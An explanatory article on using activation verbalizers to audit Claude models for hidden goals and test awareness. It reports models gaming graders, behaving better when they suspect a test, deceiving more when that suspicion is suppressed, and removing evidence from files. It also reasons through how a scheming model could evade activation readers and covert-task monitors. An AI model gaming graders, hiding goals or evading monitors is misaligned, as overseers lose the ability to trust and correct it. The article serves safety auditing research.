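By May 2026, Anthropic was using a verbalizer on a larger scale. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, it sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes and used the verbalizer to read 50 random tokens in each. In about 5% of episodes, a classifier built on Claude found reasoning about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. A second classifier judged that in 0.5% of all episodes the model adapted its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic suspects that 5% is too low, because most tokens went unread, and does not trust the method to give precise rates.

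An outsider would also want to know whether such readings influenced training, since training pressure can make a reader unreliable. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, but sometimes fixed training problems it had found through the features. That statement covers the sparse autoencoder's features but not the verbalizer's text. Where it describes the Opus 4.8 readings, Anthropic does not say whether anyone changed the training because of them.

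### Suspicion of being tested

A scheming model would behave well when it believed it was being tested, so auditors want to know when a model believes this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to read Opus 4.6 and flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions referred to a test. The readings changed as expected when the researchers made the belief more or less likely.

| What the researchers varied | Compared on | Share of transcripts flagged |
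|---|---|---|
| Tests or real use | 16 evaluations and several samples of real use | Above 5% on 10 evaluations; 4% for real coding sessions |
| Strength of the model's internal representation of being tested | Six evaluations | Rose when they strengthened it and fell when they weakened it, on all six |
| Realism of the prompts | 11 evaluations | Lower or unchanged with realistic prompts, on all 11 |

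A description can mention a question's format without suggesting that the model suspects a test, so the automated grader looked for direct references to a benchmark or test. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor. It comes from only 50 coding sessions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with a rate of 6% is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic reports much higher rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

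These rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If false alarms were independent, a 4% rate over 50 tokens would mean about one false alarm per 1,200 tokens. Researchers who read 500 tokens would then flag about a third of harmless transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

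For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the activations at one fixed position in each turn, the colon after "Assistant". After removing scenarios that mention testing, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of turns in its automated audits, mostly without any mention in the model's text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real internal coding sessions, it found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%). These sessions are a larger control sample than 50 transcripts, but Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes conversations, which its audits often simulate. A probe for the same belief agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

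The suspicion of being tested seems to affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly cooperation with misuse. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic also saw large increases in unprompted deception and important omissions. Suppression made the model's output somewhat worse in general, so removing the suspicion may not explain the whole increase. Still, a verbalizer can help an auditor decide which good behaviour to discount, even if it never finds a hidden goal.

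### Why finding nothing counts for less

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference between a finding and a clean report. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden goal, and that the oracle reports a goal for 60% of the models that have one (its detection rate) and 5% of the models that don't (its false-alarm rate).

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal. The reader reports 60 of them and misses 40. Of the 900 without a goal, it wrongly reports 45 and gives 855 a clean report. The probability of a hidden goal after a clean report is therefore

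$$\frac{40}{40 + 855} \approx 4.5\%$$

After a report of a goal, it is $60/(60+45)$, or about 57%.

If every model with a hidden goal evades the oracle and detection falls to 5%, the oracle reports a goal equally often whether or not the model has one. The probability that the model has a hidden goal then stays at 10% after either report. If a model with a hidden goal is equally likely to be evasive or not, the average detection rate is 32.5%, and a clean report lowers the probability to about 7.3%.

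| Models with a hidden goal that evade the reader | Average detection | Probability after a clean report | Probability after a report of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Half | 32.5% | 7.3% | 42% |
| All | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Even without evasion, a report of a hidden goal shifts the odds much more than a clean report does. Let $d$ be the oracle's detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. A report of a goal multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by $d/f$, which is 12 here. A clean report multiplies them by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, which is about 0.42, a 2.4-fold reduction. For a clean report to reduce the odds 12-fold at the same false-alarm rate, the oracle would have to detect about 92% of hidden goals.

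Evasion also limits what a better reader can achieve. Let $e$ be the probability that a model with a hidden goal evades the reader completely, and let $d$ now be the detection rate for the other models with a goal. A clean report then multiplies the odds by

$$e + (1-e)\,\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

This can't be lower than $e$. If $e$ is one half, a reader that detected every non-evasive goal would still leave a probability of 5.3%.

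Repeating the reading doesn't remove this limit. If there were no evasion, five independent clean readings would lower the probability of scheming from 10% to about 0.15%. With even odds of evasion, they would lower it only to about 5.3%, because a model that evades the reader once would presumably do so every time. An auditor who treated the readings as independent evidence would be far too confident.

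Real detection rates may be much lower than 60%. In the game where auditors look for a model's hidden drive to exploit reward models, Anthropic reports that an auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helps, but failing to find a hidden motive is still very weak evidence that there isn't one. If an auditor detected 15% of hidden motives and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would lower a 10% probability of a hidden motive only to about 8.6%.

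A positive report isn't proof either. If only 1% of models had a hidden goal, a positive report from the reader in the example would raise the probability that a model has one to about 11%, so most such reports would be false alarms. But unlike a clean report, a report of something specific gives the auditor something to investigate, as with Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian.

The value of $e$ probably varies across hidden goals. A scheming model has a reason to hide its goal from an oracle, unlike a model with an accidental quirk. A clean report is therefore likely to be least informative about scheming goals, which are the ones auditors most want to rule out.

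### What a scheming model would need

To evade a reader without outside help, a model would need to know about the reader, have some influence over its own activations or training, and be able to keep using its goal while hiding it.

Later models may learn about activation readers by training on public papers and code. The Claude audits also show that models sometimes represent a grader that nobody has mentioned. But a grader examines a model's output, and none of the descriptions quoted above shows a model reasoning about a tool that reads its activations. When Mythos Preview removed evidence from its files, the verbalizer could still describe what it was doing, which suggests that the model was not evading the verbalizer in that case. This case can't show how often models do evade it, because a system card is less likely to include cases where the verbalizer missed the concealment.

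There is much less evidence about whether a model can control its own activations well enough to evade a reader. In the experiments on evasion, researchers did the training that made content unreadable. A model might instead influence its successors' training through the work it does for a developer. One of Anthropic's threat models covers AI systems with heavy responsibilities, extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic thinks this threat model applies to Opus 4.8, though it does not believe that Opus 4.8 raises the risk above the level it assessed for Mythos Preview. This is evidence that a model might have the opportunity to interfere with training, but it doesn't show that the model would know how to make a goal unreadable.

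A model could also affect an audit without changing any activations, because Claude models grade much of the evidence, including the verbalizer's descriptions. Anthropic tests for one form of bias by telling a model that Claude wrote the transcript it is grading. Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Simple favouritism is therefore unlikely to matter much, but these tests don't cover deliberate collusion. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the broader concern that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

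There is more direct evidence on the last requirement, keeping a goal in use while hiding it, although the tests involve text and actions instead of activations. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the monitor could see its reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. At high levels of reasoning, Mythos Preview's advantage came from not mentioning the side task in its written reasoning. Activation readers would be most valuable in such cases, because the text contains less evidence.

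In another test, an investigator tried to extract a secret password from each model in 50 conversations. Opus 4.6 kept the secret best, but no model was particularly robust over long conversations. Based on all its tests, Anthropic is moderately confident that a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview could not keep secrets well enough to evade detection during its alignment assessment.

Anthropic gives several reasons for not being more confident. The tests do not closely match the situations of interest, and a model might deliberately underperform. The secrets were also in the prompt, which may make them unrealistically hard to keep, and a goal acquired during training might be easier to conceal. These tests are the best available basis for estimating $e$, but a model that can't keep a password secret in conversation might still have a goal that an activation reader misses, and one that controls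 its text very well might have no control over its activations.

### Honest but incomplete reports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly where the original model would not, which is the main argument for trusting it more than the model's own answers. They add that a model answering a question about its beliefs can look back over the whole conversation and reach a new conclusion, while a verbalizer receives only one activation.

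The auditing game gives this argument some support. A verbalizer built from the secret-keeping model still sometimes named the motive, so the model's tendency to conceal did not fully carry over to the verbalizer.

There is also evidence that verbalizers can bring out information that a model fails to report for other reasons. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. This shows that activations can contain more than a model's answers reveal. The result is weaker evidence about honesty, because Qwen3-8B probably couldn't report these things reliably and had no reason to hide them. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the method might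 add less for a stronger model.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that the reward leads to a full description. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions left out a suspicion that Opus 4.6 had openly written down, so an omission may have nothing to do with dishonesty.

Bersia and Gaintseva, and Fornasiere and colleagues, found learned blind spots in question-answering oracles. Nobody has shown the same effect in an NLA, so these findings don't refute the argument about honest verbalizers. But that argument is no reason to trust a question-answering oracle, because its training doesn't reward it for describing everything. Bazzani and Mossing's results are more relevant to NLAs, because their basic NLA missed secrets that were easier to read at other layers.

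Both positions can be right, because an honest verbalizer can still leave out a goal. If the argument about honesty holds, it is a reason to take a reported goal more seriously, even from a verbalizer built from the suspect model. It is a much weaker reason to trust a report that mentions no hidden goal. Nobody has tested the argument on a model that was actually scheming, or on one that had learned to hide its goal from a verbalizer.

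### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic commits to making an "affirmative case" for models at one level of AI research ability. This case must identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. In its April 2026 alignment risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) sets out a threat model, specific ways harm could occur, and evidence about them. It revised the report three days later to clarify that some conclusions covered only failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

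Claims based on activation readers need similar limits. No current evidence justifies concluding that a model has no hidden goal because a reader found none. Using the invented numbers from above, a developer could defend the narrower claim that a reader with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate found no goal of a certain kind on a stated set of prompts, layers and tokens. If the model is not evading the reader, this result lowers the probability of such a goal from 10% to 4.5%.

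For that claim to hold, the developer would have to:

- measure both rates on versions of the same model, using planted goals that resemble the ones it wants to rule out
- keep the reader's output out of training, including any text it produces, and disclose any changes to training or choices between versions that followed from it
- argue separately that the model is unlikely to be able to evade the reader
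- show that the model's behaviour gives no sign of the goal, including in situations where it has no reason to suspect a test

The argument about evasion is the hardest to make. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview lacks the necessary secret-keeping ability is a start, but a developer would need to repeat the tests for every new model and should extend them from text to activations. It could plant a goal in a copy of the model, ask the copy to conceal it, and measure whether the oracle's detection rate falls. If the rate didn't fall, that would be reassuring only if the copy had really tried to conceal the goal.

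Auditors may also have little time. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. A day is enough to read selected activations, but probably not to build new model organisms and measure detection and false-alarm rates properly. A developer could do this work on earlier snapshots, provided it checked that the rates still held for the final model.

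Activation oracles can support other parts of a safety case even if these conditions are only partly met. A developer can use them to find evaluations that the model probably recognized as tests, and give less weight to its good behaviour there. The developer can also commit in advance to delaying a release if an oracle reports a specific kind of goal and an independent method supports the finding. This commitment relies on positive reports, which are stronger evidence than reports that find no hidden goal. However, it would lose much of its value if the developer could respond by retraining the model until the oracle stopped reporting the goal.

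Anthropic's overall conclusions do not depend on activation readers alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's assessment that alignment risk for Opus 4.8 is very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. Part of the case for Mythos Preview was that it probably couldn't carry out complex covert tasks reliably, whatever its goals. If later models can, a safety case will have to rely more on evidence that they have no harmful goals, and a clean report from an activation reader is currently weak evidence of that.
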